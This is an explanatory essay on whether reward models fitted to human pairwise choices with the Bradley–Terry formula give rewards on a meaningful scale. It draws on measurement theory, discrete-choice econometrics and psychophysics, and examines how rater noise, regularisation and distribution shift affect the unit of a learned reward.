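# Does a reward function learned from human choices keep a meaningful scale under distribution shift?

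## What does it mean for a reward to have a meaningful scale?

A reward function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for the outcomes someone prefers. "Reward" is the machine-learning term for what economists and philosophers call "utility." People average these numbers, weighted by probability, or compare the difference between two of them with the difference between two others. Whether that arithmetic is legitimate depends on how the numbers were set, and in many AI systems they are learned from many human choices.

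Developers collect choices because choosing is easier than scoring. Zhao observed in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, that a rater may not know whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but may still confidently pick the better of two responses. Developers show a person one prompt and two responses, record which one they prefer, and repeat this over many prompts and people. They use these comparisons to train a reward model, a neural network that outputs a reward for a prompt and a response.

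Something has to connect the rewards with the choices. The usual connection is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of his course on training from human feedback, describes as the backbone of reward modelling. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The probability that a person chooses A over B is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

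The formula depends only on the reward gap, r(A) − r(B). A gap of zero gives a 50% probability of choosing A, a gap of one point about 73%, and a gap of two points about 88%. The gap equals the log-odds of choosing A, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of choosing A to the probability of choosing B. The formula follows from a particular assumption about noise in people's judgements. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

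Developers then use the finished reward model in one of two ways. They can generate several responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest reward, which requires only the order of the rewards. Or they can train a language model to maximize reward minus a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model. In this case, the size of the gaps between rewards also matters. If λ is the weight on the penalty, the best trained model multiplies the reference model's odds of A against B by e^(gap/λ), which follows from a result that Zhao proves. When λ is 1, a gap of one point multiplies the odds by about 2.7 and a gap of two points by about 7.4.

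### Ordinal and interval scales

Psychologists have long faced the problem of which conclusions a set of numbers can support. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years considering whether human sensation can be measured, and its members still disagreed at the end. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) proposed a simpler test, which classifies scales by the ways their numbers can be changed and still serve their purpose.

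Someone without a thermometer, who can tell only which of two days was warmer, could label three days 1, 2 and 3 from coolest to warmest, or equally well 1, 2 and 50. These labels form an ordinal scale, on which only the order carries information. On a mercury thermometer, equal expansions of the mercury mark equal steps of temperature, so the readings form an interval scale. The zero and the size of a degree are still conventions, but the relative sizes of temperature differences are not.

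Converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit preserves the ratios between differences but not the ratios between readings. The conversion is a positive affine transformation, meaning that it multiplies each reading by a positive number (1.8) and then adds a constant (32). Readings of 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius become 50, 68 and 104 degrees Fahrenheit. The second reading looks twice as hot as the first in Celsius, but not in Fahrenheit. The second rise is twice the first on both scales, since the rises are 10 and 20 degrees in Celsius and 18 and 36 degrees in Fahrenheit.

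Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, turned this into a definition. A numerical statement is meaningful if and only if every admissible change of scale leaves its truth or falsity unchanged. They applied the test to whole statements, not to operations such as addition. On an interval scale, it is meaningful to say that January's average maximum temperature exceeded February's, but not that the maximum temperatures of two days add up to more than that of a third, though both claims involve adding temperatures. They also argued that the choice of Fahrenheit is arbitrary, since otherwise some meteorological experiment would favour it over centigrade, and the idea of such an experiment is absurd.

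For learned rewards, a quantity is *identified* when unlimited data, together with the stated assumptions, would fix it uniquely. If a quantity is not identified, collecting more comparisons cannot settle it. A claim is *meaningful* when it has the same truth value under every reward function that the data and assumptions allow. A claim can be meaningful even when some quantities are not identified. For example, no thermometer reading identifies the size of a degree, but many claims about temperature are meaningful because their truth does not depend on which degree one picks.

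### What preferences over lotteries can fix

The order of the outcomes is not enough for choosing under uncertainty. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker decides whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If getting wet has utility 0, carrying the umbrella 5, and walking dry and unencumbered 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility (the average of the utilities, weighted by their probabilities) of 5, and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the order is the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. So for expected utility to give a stable answer, there must be facts about the walker's utilities beyond their order.

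Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, showed that the relative sizes of differences in utility can be inferred from preferences over lotteries, which yield one outcome or another with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. She is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4. If Amsterdam has utility 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must have utility 4. In both cases, the difference between Amsterdam and Bangkok is three times the difference between Bangkok and Cardiff.

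Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that this works in general for anyone whose preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: a person who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in preference, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
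- Independence: mixing the same third outcome, with the same probability, into two lotteries does not change which of them the person prefers.

A person's preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there is a utility function whose expected value ranks all lotteries as the person does. This function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, so utility is measured on an interval scale, like temperature in Celsius. Its zero and unit are arbitrary, but ratios of differences in utility are meaningful.

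The claim about ratios can even be stated without putting numbers on preferences. Suppose someone prefers A to B by α times as much as they prefer C to D. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) rearranges this into indifference between two lotteries. One gives A with probability 1/(1+α) and D otherwise; the other gives B with the same probability and C otherwise. For α = 2, the first lottery gives a one-third chance of A and a two-thirds chance of D, and the second gives a one-third chance of B and a two-thirds chance of C. An experimenter could ask the person whether they are indifferent between the two.

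People violate the axioms, and not only through carelessness. In a well-known problem from the economist Maurice Allais, many people choose a certain $2,400 over a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. When the 66% chance of $2,400 is removed from both options, many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. This violates independence, so no utility function can explain both choices by expected value. Lambert thinks "essentially none" of the conditions hold for human feedback, because preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on framing, and can be circular for complex material, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

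These are good reasons not to treat the theorem as a description of raters. It is still useful as a limit on what choices can reveal, since even a perfectly consistent chooser who answered every possible question about lotteries would leave the zero and the unit undetermined. Raters for reward models seldom see lotteries. They compare one definite response with another, and the Bradley–Terry model estimates differences in reward from how often people choose each response. Nothing guarantees that these differences agree with those obtained from lotteries.

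### Unit, offset, and a common unit across regions

The word "scale" can refer to a reward function's overall unit, its offset, or whether the unit is the same in two regions of outcomes. The unit is the size of one point, and multiplying all rewards by a positive number changes it. The offset is a constant added to every reward in a set, which leaves the differences between those rewards unchanged.

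An invented example shows how they differ. An assistant receives cookery questions and tax questions equally often. In both subjects a poor answer has reward 0 and a fair one has reward 1, but a good answer has reward 3 in cookery and 2 in tax. The developer must choose between version A, which gives good cookery answers and poor tax answers, and version B, which does the opposite. Each version amounts to a lottery with an even chance of a cookery answer or a tax answer.

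| Change to the rewards | Expected reward of A | Expected reward of B | Better version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.0 | A |
| Double all rewards | 3.0 | 2.0 | A |
| Add 10 to all rewards | 11.5 | 11.0 | A |
| Add 10 to tax rewards only | 6.5 | 6.0 | A |
| Double tax rewards only | 1.5 | 2.0 | B |

The overall unit of a reward function does not affect how it ranks lotteries, because doubling every reward doubles the expected reward of every lottery. Doubling the rewards does change the balance between reward and a KL penalty, but a developer can undo this by also doubling the penalty's coefficient λ.

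Adding the same offset to every reward is just as harmless. An offset on the tax rewards alone is harmless here only because both versions get tax questions equally often. If one version got more of them, it would receive the extra 10 points more often and might win for that reason. Zhao shows that adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to one prompt leaves every Bradley–Terry probability unchanged, so a reward model can have a different offset for each prompt.

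Doubling only the tax rewards reverses the choice but changes no preference within either subject. A fair tax answer is still halfway between a poor one and a good one, and the rankings of lotteries over tax answers and of lotteries over cookery answers stay the same. A developer who knew all of a person's preferences within each set of lotteries could not tell the original rewards from the altered ones. Those preferences don't identify the relative size of the two units, so they give no meaning to the claim that "a good cookery answer is a bigger improvement than a good tax answer".

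A single question involving both cookery and tax can tell the two reward functions apart, which no number of questions about tax alone can do. The construction from Bowling and colleagues works here too, with A and B taken from cookery and C and D from tax. Under the original rewards, the person should be indifferent between a lottery with a 40% chance of a good cookery answer and a 60% chance of a poor tax answer, and one with a 40% chance of a poor cookery answer and a 60% chance of a good tax answer. Both have expected reward 1.2. With the tax rewards doubled, the person should clearly prefer the second lottery, which then has expected reward 2.4, while the first stays at 1.2.

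The Bradley–Terry model assumes that all regions share a common unit of reward, measured in log-odds. It treats a 73% preference as a gap of one point whether the choice is about cooking or tax. That point may or may not represent the same amount of what people care about in each region. A learned reward keeps a meaningful scale if one point means the same in the region where a system now acts as in the region where people made their choices.

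### Four forms of distribution shift

Distribution shift occurs when developers use a reward function in situations that differ from those it was learned from. It takes four forms, which often occur together. For example, an assistant launched in a new country may get unfamiliar questions from unfamiliar users.

One form of distribution shift is new prompts or options. A reward model trained on cookery questions may have to score answers about tax, or the prompts may stay the same while the responses become unlike any that raters saw. Training a language model against the reward tends to change the responses in this way by itself, since it is meant to move the model towards responses it used to give rarely. Zhao gives a medical case in which a rater prefers a cautious answer to a shorter one that leaves out an important caveat. The label doesn't show how much the rater valued caution relative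 to brevity, or how the same rater would judge two longer answers, but the reward model still has to score those answers.

A new environment is another form of distribution shift. In reinforcement learning, an environment is the set of rules by which actions lead to outcomes. Someone might learn a reward from how people steer a delivery robot through one warehouse, then use it in a second warehouse where the floor is slippery and the same action takes the robot somewhere else.

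A shift can also introduce new states or change the probabilities of familiar ones. A state is a feature of the world outside the chooser's control, such as the weather on the day of the walk. If the reward was learned only from choices made on dry days, rain is a new state. A change in probabilities alone can also matter. With the umbrella utilities of 0, 5 and 10, reducing the chance of rain from 0.6 to 0.1 raises the expected utility of leaving the umbrella from 4 to 9, while the expected utility of taking it stays at 5. This calculation assumes that a unit of utility in the rain equals a unit in the sun.

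The remaining form of distribution shift is a change in the people involved. The people who label responses are often not the ones who will use the system, and Lambert lists whether workplace labels transfer to end users as an open question. Even if the two groups had the same preferences, they might not value the options equally. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's holiday example, two travellers may have the same preferences over Amsterdam, Bangkok, Cardiff and every lottery among them, while one would love to go to Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it least.

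## Where does the unit of a learned reward come from?

Raters who compare the same two responses sometimes disagree, and one rater may choose differently on different days. The Bradley–Terry model estimates the size of a reward gap from how often these choices differ. The unit of a learned reward therefore depends on what makes people's choices vary and on what developers assume about that variation.

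### Deriving the formula from noisy choices

Economists derive the formula from a *random utility* model, in which people choose based on a true reward plus random noise. The true rewards of two responses are r\*(A) and r\*(B), and the gap between them is Δ = r\*(A) − r\*(B).

1. At the moment of choice, the person acts on r\*(A) + ε_A and r\*(B) + ε_B, where ε_A and ε_B are random noise.
2. The person chooses the response with the larger sum, so they choose A when ε_B is smaller than Δ + ε_A.
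3. The two noise terms are independent and follow the same extreme-value (or Gumbel) distribution, in which the probability of a value below x is exp(−e^(−βx)). The larger β is, the less the noise varies.
4. If the noise on A happens to equal t, the person chooses A with probability exp(−e^(−β(Δ+t))). Averaging this over all values of t gives the overall probability of choosing A.

A substitution makes the average easy. Write s for e^(−βt). When t follows the extreme-value distribution, s has density e^(−s) on the positive numbers, and the probability in step 4 becomes e^(−s·e^(−βΔ)). So

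P(A over B) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−s) · e^(−s·e^(−βΔ)) ds = 1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ))

With β equal to 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* derives the formula from the fact that the difference between two independent extreme-value variables with the same β follows a logistic distribution. Multiplying a true reward gap by β, the choice consistency, gives the log-odds.

The textbook chapter *Discrete choice models* splits the noise assumption into three parts: the noise is independent across options, follows an extreme-value distribution, and has the same spread for every option. The case for the extreme-value distribution is largely convenience. Betancourt (2026), in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, suggests that it might suit people who judge an option by its best case, because it describes the largest of many random quantities. He also points out that most related distributions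 give no simple formula for choice probabilities. Train, in *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, warns that the restrictions needed to get such formulas can make a model unrealistic.

"Noise" in choices includes more than carelessness. Train treats a choice as fully determined by factors the researcher observes and factors she does not, so the choice looks random only because she lacks information. Betancourt adds inconsistent preferences and poor elicitation as sources of noise. When developers pool choices from many raters, disagreement between raters also counts as noise, even if each rater is perfectly consistent.

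### One point is an amount of noise

Multiplying every true reward and every noise term by ten makes both sums in step 2 ten times as large, so the larger sum stays larger and the person makes the same choices. In the formula, Δ becomes 10Δ and β becomes β/10, so their product stays the same. A true gap of 2 with a β of 0.5 gives a 73% preference, and so does a true gap of 20 with a β of 0.05.

Choices therefore identify only the product βΔ, not β or Δ separately. Developers who fit the Bradley–Terry model leave β out, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. The reward they learn is β times the true reward, plus a constant. A one-point gap in this learned reward means that people choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and it equals about 0.78 standard deviations of the noise on a single response.

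That figure comes from the shape of the curve and carries no information about people. SAS's statistical software manual, *The BCHOICE Procedure*, explains that the logistic formula fixes the noise variance at π²/6, about 1.6. An analyst who fixed it at 1 would get numbers smaller by a factor of about 1.28 from the same choices.

Setting β to 1 is harmless as long as β is the same everywhere. Bierlaire's *Note on the scale parameter* stresses that the scale still exists even when the data cannot identify it, and that this matters most when someone applies the model in a specific context. Raters on a new data set may be more or less noisy than the old ones, and setting β to 1 for both groups does not make their noise equal.

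Ratios of gaps look safer because β cancels. *Discrete choice models* gives the example of travellers whose reward falls by 1.5 points for each hour of travel and by 0.05 for each dollar spent. An hour is then worth $30, and doubling both numbers leaves that value unchanged. This ratio is unusually secure because, if reward is linear in time and money, a researcher can find it by looking for travellers who split evenly between a slow train and one that is an hour faster and costs $30 more. An even split means the reward gap is zero, whatever the shape of the noise, provided the noise is the same for both trains. Raters of chatbot responses seldom compare options that vary along such measured quantities, so their ratios have to be estimated from the choice rates themselves.

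### What happens when choices never conflict

Without noise, choices between definite outcomes reveal only how a person ranks those outcomes. Bierlaire shows that as β falls towards zero, the options become equally likely to be chosen whatever their rewards, and that as β grows without limit, the person always chooses the option with the higher reward, however small the difference. A developer therefore learns less about the size of reward gaps from a flawless rater than from an erratic one, unless the developer asks the rater to choose between lotteries.

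The fitting procedure still produces a number despite this lack of information. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives the standard training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the rater's choice. If every rater preferred A to B, the loss per label is 0.31 when the gap between their rewards is 1, 0.0067 when it is 5 and 0.000045 when it is 10. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimizes it.

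The same thing happens with a whole data set. If a reward function ranks every labelled pair as the raters did, doubling it widens every gap in the right direction and makes every label more probable, as does each further doubling. Statisticians call such labels *separable*. The labels fix only the order within each pair, so something else has to limit the reward's scale.

One possible source of the unit is regularisation, a penalty that developers add to the loss to keep a model's numbers small. Suppose all raters prefer A to B, and the developer adds (c/2) × gap² to the average loss, where the gap is the difference between the rewards for A and B. With the same rater choices, the gap that minimises the total loss is 1.6 points when c is 0.1, 3.4 when c is 0.01 and 5.2 when c is 0.001.

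Early stopping, which means ending training before the loss reaches its minimum, has a similar effect. If training starts from a gap of zero and follows the slope of the loss in very small steps, the gap g after training time t satisfies g + e^g = t + 1. The gap is about 2.2 points at time 10, 4.6 at time 100 and 6.9 at time 1,000. It grows slowly, but it affects any language model that developers later train on the reward. With a KL penalty of weight 1, a gap of 2.2 multiplies the odds of the better response by about 9, and a gap of 6.9 multiplies them by about 1,000.

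A developer could correct for this by changing the penalty weight if all gaps grew in proportion, but they may not. In the same example, a pair with ten times as many labels trains ten times as fast, so its gap could be 4.6 when another pair's is 2.2. Raters were unanimous about both pairs, so the ratio of about 2 reflects only the number of labels.

Real raters disagree, but a data set with one label per pair cannot contain conflicting labels for the same pair. Conflict then appears only between pairs that the reward model treats as alike. Suppose the only difference the model can detect between the responses in 100 pairs is length, and raters chose the longer response in 73 of them. The model will assign about one point to being longer. A network large enough to tell all 100 pairs apart could fit every label separately, and the gaps would start growing again. A reward gap can therefore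 reflect the rate of disagreement among raters, the training settings, or both, and its size alone does not show which.

### How the assumed shape of the noise changes the ratios

When labels conflict and a developer has enough of them to know the choice rates exactly, the gaps still depend on the assumed shape of the noise. The main alternative to extreme-value noise is normal (bell-curve) noise. The table converts three choice rates into gaps under each assumption. In the normal column, one point is one standard deviation of the difference between the two noise terms.

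| Rate of choosing A | Gap, logistic | Gap, normal | Multiple of smallest gap, logistic | Multiple of smallest gap, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73.1% | 1.0 | 0.62 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 88.1% | 2.0 | 1.18 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 3.09 | 6.9 | 5.0 |

The two gap columns use different units, but changing the units cannot make them agree, because the largest gap is 6.9 times the smallest in one column and 5.0 times the smallest in the other. A claim about the ratio of two gaps can therefore be true under one assumption and false under the other, so choice rates alone do not make such a claim meaningful.

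The logistic and normal assumptions give similar choice probabilities for moderate preferences but differ at the extremes. Under the logistic formula, each additional point in the reward gap multiplies the odds by about 2.7, whatever the odds already are. Large values are much rarer in normal noise, so a small increase in the gap removes most of the remaining choices of the lower-reward option. Raising the probability of choosing the higher-reward option from 99.9% to 99.99% takes another 2.3 points under the logistic formula, a third of the existing gap, but only 0.63 under the normal, a fifth.

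Thurstone, the psychologist who founded this kind of measurement in the 1920s, proposed in *A Mental Unit of Measurement* to test the normal curve by whether it gives a consistent scale, and to try other curves if it fails. For example, if raters prefer A to B and B to C at 73.1% each, the gap between A and C should equal the sum of the two smaller gaps. The logistic formula then predicts that they prefer A to C 88.1% of the time, and the normal predicts 89.1%. A developer would need something like 4,000 comparisons of A with C to detect that difference, even with the other two rates known exactly. Near 99.9%, the predicted rates of choosing the less preferred option differ more in proportion, but such choices are so rare that a few misplaced clicks would hide the difference.

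The choice of curve therefore matters most for extreme outcomes, where the data provide the least evidence for choosing between curves. These outcomes also carry great weight in decisions under risk. In an invented example, raters prefer an improved answer to an ordinary one 73.1% of the time, and prefer the ordinary answer to a harmful one 99.9% of the time. A developer can keep the ordinary answer or switch to a system that gives the improved answer with probability 0.85 and the harmful one with probability 0.15. If the ordinary answer has a reward of zero, the switch has an expected reward of 0.85 × 1.0 − 0.15 × 6.9, or about −0.19, under the logistic formula. Under the normal formula, it is 0.85 × 0.62 − 0.15 × 3.09, or about +0.06. With the same choice rates, keeping the ordinary answer has the higher expected reward under the logistic formula, but switching does under the normal.

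### Is discriminability the same as strength of preference?

Even if everyone agreed on the curve, an amount of noise might not be a sensible unit for what people care about. Psychologists have argued about this since 1860, when Gustav Fechner proposed measuring sensation in "just noticeable differences", the smallest changes people can detect.

Thurstone rejected Fechner's unit, the just noticeable difference, but still measured the distance between two items by how often people confuse them. He argued that the chance of noticing a difference rises smoothly, so the 75%-correct cut-off for "just noticeable" is arbitrary. His own unit was the standard deviation of the quality that people perceive in one standard item. He meant it for things with no physical measure, such as the excellence of handwriting or the pacifism of a statement about war. He did not mind whether perceived qualities really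 lie along a line, as long as they behave as if they do. On this view, there is no hidden strength of preference behind the choice rates that the unit could fail to measure.

In 1959, R. Duncan Luce gave another justification for the approach, one that needs no noise distribution. He assumed that the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever other options are available, and showed that each option then has a value such that the odds equal the ratio of the two values. The logarithm of an option's value is its Bradley–Terry reward. The odds themselves can measure how strongly someone favours A over B.

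There is some evidence that the smaller the differences people can detect, the faster perceived magnitude grows. Ross (1997) reports this pattern across many senses, with context held constant and detectable differences measured as proportions of the physical stimulus. But this is a correlation between senses, and it concerns sensations such as loudness. It does not show that two equally detectable differences within one sense feel equal, let alone that they matter equally.

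Stevens (1961), in *Toward a Resolution of the Fechner-Thurstone Legacy*, thought it a mistake to use the just noticeable difference as a unit of magnitude. It measures the variability of judgements, so magnitude would be measured in units of leftover noise, "a notion as curious as it seems improbable". He made the same complaint about Thurstone's extension of the method to values and attitudes. In *October 22, 1850*, a set of teaching notes, Woodruff (2002) points out that people confuse 100 grams with 104 about as often as they confuse 1,000 grams with 1,040, yet the 40-gram difference feels larger than the 4-gram one. Dzhafarov and Colonius reply that critics of Fechner's mathematics, including Luce, have misread him. That may answer the objections to how he derived his scale, but a scale that consistently measures how easily people confuse two things could still be a poor measure of how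 much the difference matters to them.

The problem is sharper for preferences between chatbot answers. Suppose raters see a correct answer about a medicine, the same answer with a spelling slip, and the same answer with a dangerous dose. They prefer the correct answer to each of the others 99.9% of the time, so both reward gaps are 6.9 points. If discriminability is strength of preference, the raters mind the spelling slip as much as the dangerous dose.

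A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these comparisons predicts that raters choosing between the misspelt answer and the dangerous one would split evenly. Almost all of them would choose the misspelt one, the sort of inconsistency that Thurstone's test could catch. But adding the missing comparison does not help much. If raters prefer the misspelt answer to the dangerous one 99.9% of the time, adding the gaps puts the misspelt answer at −6.9 and the dangerous answer at −13.8, with the correct answer at 0. The dangerous answer is then only twice as bad as the misspelt one. Maximising expected reward would then mean choosing a 49% risk of the dangerous answer, with a correct answer otherwise, over a certain misspelling. For the dangerous answer to come out a thousand times as bad as the misspelt one, raters would have to prefer the correct answer to the dangerous one with about one reversal in 10^3000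 comparisons, and no rater is that reliable.

A defender of Thurstone's model could reasonably reply that the spelling comparison is unfair. The two answers are identical apart from one word, so nearly all the noise cancels out and raters notice a trivial difference almost every time. If the spelling mistake instead appeared in one of two separately written answers of equal quality, raters might prefer the answer without it only 52% of the time, a gap of 0.08 points. The gap of 6.9 points for the dangerous dose would then make it more than 80 times as bad as the spelling mistake, which is at least more believable. But that figure depends on choosing the right amount of noise to measure the mistake against, and it still understates any harm so obvious that raters choose the harmful answer only when they aren't paying attention.

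Stevens's objection covers the slip and the dangerous dose because it doesn't depend on treating detection as a measure of importance. As a general rule, though, it discards useful evidence. Choice rates are informative about strength of preference when people waver because the options are close in value. If raters hesitate between two cookery answers for that reason, a 75% preference probably does reflect a larger difference in value than a 55% preference. When two differences are both obvious, only other evidence, such as choices between lotteries or what people would pay, could show which matters more.

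Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* identifies a limit of his method. Differences that people notice equally often are equal only if the specimens are equally ambiguous. In his example, judges rate three handwriting specimens, and the standard deviation of their ratings is one and a half times as large for B as for A, and one and a half times as large for C as for B. B's average rating is one of A's standard deviations above A's average, and C's is one of B's standard deviations above B's. In both comparisons 71% of judges prefer the better specimen, although C's lead over B is one and a half times B's lead over A. Thurstone was willing to assume equal ambiguity for lifted weights, where the cylinders look alike, but he thought it "hardly likely" for English compositions and wanted experimenters to check it in each case.

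## Does the unit change when choices become harder or noisier?

Thurstone's concern about unequal ambiguity can apply to a whole region of use. Where raters choose less consistently than they did in the training data, β is lower, so each point of learned reward represents a larger difference in true reward.

In an invented example, raters choose between a good and a poor answer to each of two kinds of request. On familiar requests, such as rewording an email, the true gap between the answers is 1 and β is 2. On unfamiliar requests, such as checking the tax clauses of a contract, the true gap is 8, but raters struggle to tell the answers apart, and β is 0.25.

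| | Familiar requests | Unfamiliar requests |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 1 | 8 |
| Choice consistency (β) | 2 | 0.25 |
| Learned gap (β × true gap) | 2 | 2 |
| Rate of choosing the good answer | 88% | 88% |
| True reward in one learned point | 0.5 | 4 |

The stakes differ by a factor of eight and the choices look identical. A million more labels would only confirm the 88%.

A developer can still use the learned reward to pick the best of several answers to a request, because it orders answers correctly within each kind of request. But it can mislead a developer who has to weigh one kind against the other. Suppose an update could repair either 60 poor answers to familiar requests or 20 poor answers to unfamiliar ones. The learned rewards total 120 points for the familiar requests and 40 for the unfamiliar ones, but the true totals are 60 and 160, so the developer would choose the wrong repair.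 Training with a KL penalty of weight 1 would also give the wrong result. The learned reward gap multiplies the odds of the good answer by about 7 for both kinds of request, while the true gaps would multiply them by about 3 for familiar requests and about 3,000 for unfamiliar ones.

*Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises this worry about real preference data, which cover subjects that vary in how hard they are to judge. It compares using one Bradley–Terry scale for all of them to using one rating system for chess, Go and poker. Luck matters more in poker, so a large difference in skill there might produce only a small difference in rating.

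### Pooling data sets with different amounts of noise

Econometricians ran into the problem decades earlier when they tried to combine different surveys. In 1993 Swait and Louviere pointed out that the unit of a logit model (the family that includes Bradley–Terry) is inversely related to the variance of the noise, so two groups with identical tastes can produce different estimates. *How Indecisiveness in Choice Behaviour affects the Magnitude of Parameter Estimates* warns that marketing researchers often take larger estimates in one group of consumers as a sign of stronger preferences, when that group may simply choose more decisively.

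The standard remedy is to pool the two data sets and estimate a relative scale factor. *Uses of the Logit Scaling Approach in Stated Preference Analysis*, by Mark Bradley (not the Bradley of Bradley–Terry) and Daly, explains and tests this method. The analyst writes each option's reward as a weighted sum of its features, uses the same weights for both data sets, and multiplies every reward in the second set by the scale factor. This factor is the standard deviation of the noise in the first set divided by that in the second, and the analyst estimates it together with the weights.

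The learned reward for the travellers described earlier falls by 1.5 points per hour of travel and 0.05 per dollar. If a second survey gives 0.75 and 0.025, multiplying the first reward by 0.5 gives the second, and an hour is worth $30 in both. If the second survey instead gives 0.75 and 0.05, no single factor converts one reward into the other.

The method assumes that at least some tastes are equal in both data sets. Bradley and Daly require at least two shared weights, because any change in a single shared weight would look like a change of scale. With two, the analyst can check whether both shrank in the same proportion. Even if they did, the second group might be twice as noisy, or it might be equally noisy but care half as much about both time and money. The choices can't distinguish these explanations, so the analyst has to assume equal tastes to rule out the second.

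The developer could use the same assumption to correct the scale in the example of the two kinds of request. Suppose fixing a spelling mistake is worth 0.1 true points everywhere. Its learned value is then 0.2 points on familiar requests and 0.025 on unfamiliar ones. The developer could infer that β is eight times lower on the unfamiliar requests and multiply their rewards by eight. But raters might care eight times less about spelling in a contract than in an email. Equal β would then give the same two learned values, and the correction would make rewards on the unfamiliar requests eight times too large relative to the familiar ones.

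In Bradley and Daly's own data, pooling worked well in one survey and less well in another. In the first, 234 Dutch rail travellers chose between pairs of train services, about 13 pairs each. Relative to the second and third choices, the scale factor was 0.76 for the fourth and fifth, 0.57 for the tenth and eleventh, and about a third from the twelfth on, apparently because the travellers got tired. Their relative tastes hardly changed, with an hour of travel worth 11.60 guilders when the model ignored fatigue and 11.24 when it allowed for it. Letting every weight change with the position of the choice improved the fit by 33 log-likelihood units for 45 extra parameters. Bradley and Daly called this improvement insignificant, though the usual test would give a p-value near 0.02.

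In the other survey, about 300 Stockholm commuters ranked nine bus services. Bradley and Daly treated each ranking as a series of choices, first the best of nine, then the best of the remaining eight, and so on. The scale factor fell from 1 at the top of the ranking to roughly 0.2 near the bottom. To check whether the method itself caused the fall, they simulated rankings with constant noise and found no such fall.

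Ignoring the change in noise distorted the ratios between weights in the bus data. Having to change buses looked 59% as bad as a 20% fare rise in the simple model, and 107% as bad once the model included scale factors. Giving each position in the ranking its own weights improved the fit much further, so a change of scale explained only part of the difference between positions. People seem to have weighed the features differently when they sorted the options they liked least.

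### Telling noise apart from taste

Other researchers have tried to measure differences in scale without assuming equal tastes. Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2010), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, gave each person their own weights and their own scale factor, which raises or lowers all the weights together. In all ten data sets they tested, models with such a factor scored better than a standard model with only individual weights, on criteria that penalise extra parameters.

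Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, argue that such results do not measure scale. People whose choices are less noisy have larger learned weights on everything, so differences in noise make the weights rise and fall together across people, but many other things do too. In their example, households choose among appliances offered with rebates or cheap loans. Some households respond strongly to any financial offer, which makes the two weights rise together, while others dislike debt and prefer rebates, which pushes the weights apart. If the overall correlation is 0.3, there is no way to tell how much of it comes from each group and how much from noise.

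The typical form of the generalised model has one parameter for all such correlation, while a model with ten weights could have 45, one for each pair. The single parameter therefore picks up whatever correlation the data contain, even though it is called "scale". Hess and Rose point out in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that choices identify only the product of scale and taste, so a better fit shows only that the model's distribution for that product is more flexible.

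Hess and Train seem right about this. Fiebig and colleagues give good evidence that a model with a scale factor predicts choices better, but its predictions depend only on the product of the scale and the preference weights. Their dispute is about differences between people, and the same algebra applies to differences between kinds of request, so a developer who compares those faces the same ambiguity.

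Hess and Rose exempt models from their criticism when the scale depends on something measured, such as a feature of the respondent or the survey, though they warn that the scale may still reflect unexplained differences in taste. The train survey is a good case for the exemption because the computer presented the pairs in random order, so there is little reason to expect a traveller to dislike transfers less at the twelfth choice than at the second.

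A developer could do something similar by giving some raters one minute and others ten minutes to compare the same pair of answers. If the extra time changes only β, the ratio of the two groups' log-odds equals the ratio of their β values. This method can't compare β between requests about emails and requests about contracts, because an experimenter can't randomly assign a request's topic while keeping the true gap between the answers the same.

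### Hard because close, or hard because hidden

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, applies these ideas directly to human feedback for AI. The true reward in Xing's account is a *deliberative* one, meaning the evaluation a rater would reach after taking in everything relevant. Actual raters have limited time and attention, so their choices follow

log-odds of A over B = η + β × (r\*(A) − r\*(B))

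Here β is an attention multiplier, which can differ from pair to pair, and η is a default tendency, such as picking the first answer or the more confident one. The formula draws on the theory of rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of choosing well against the cost of getting more information, and β is one divided by that cost. Xing says the theory motivates the formula but does not prove it.

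The default is not multiplied by β, so it matters most when attention is low. On the unfamiliar requests above, the two answers' true rewards differ by 8 points, and β times that gap is 2. If the poor answer sounds more confident and this shifts the log-odds by 2 in its favour, raters split evenly between the two answers.

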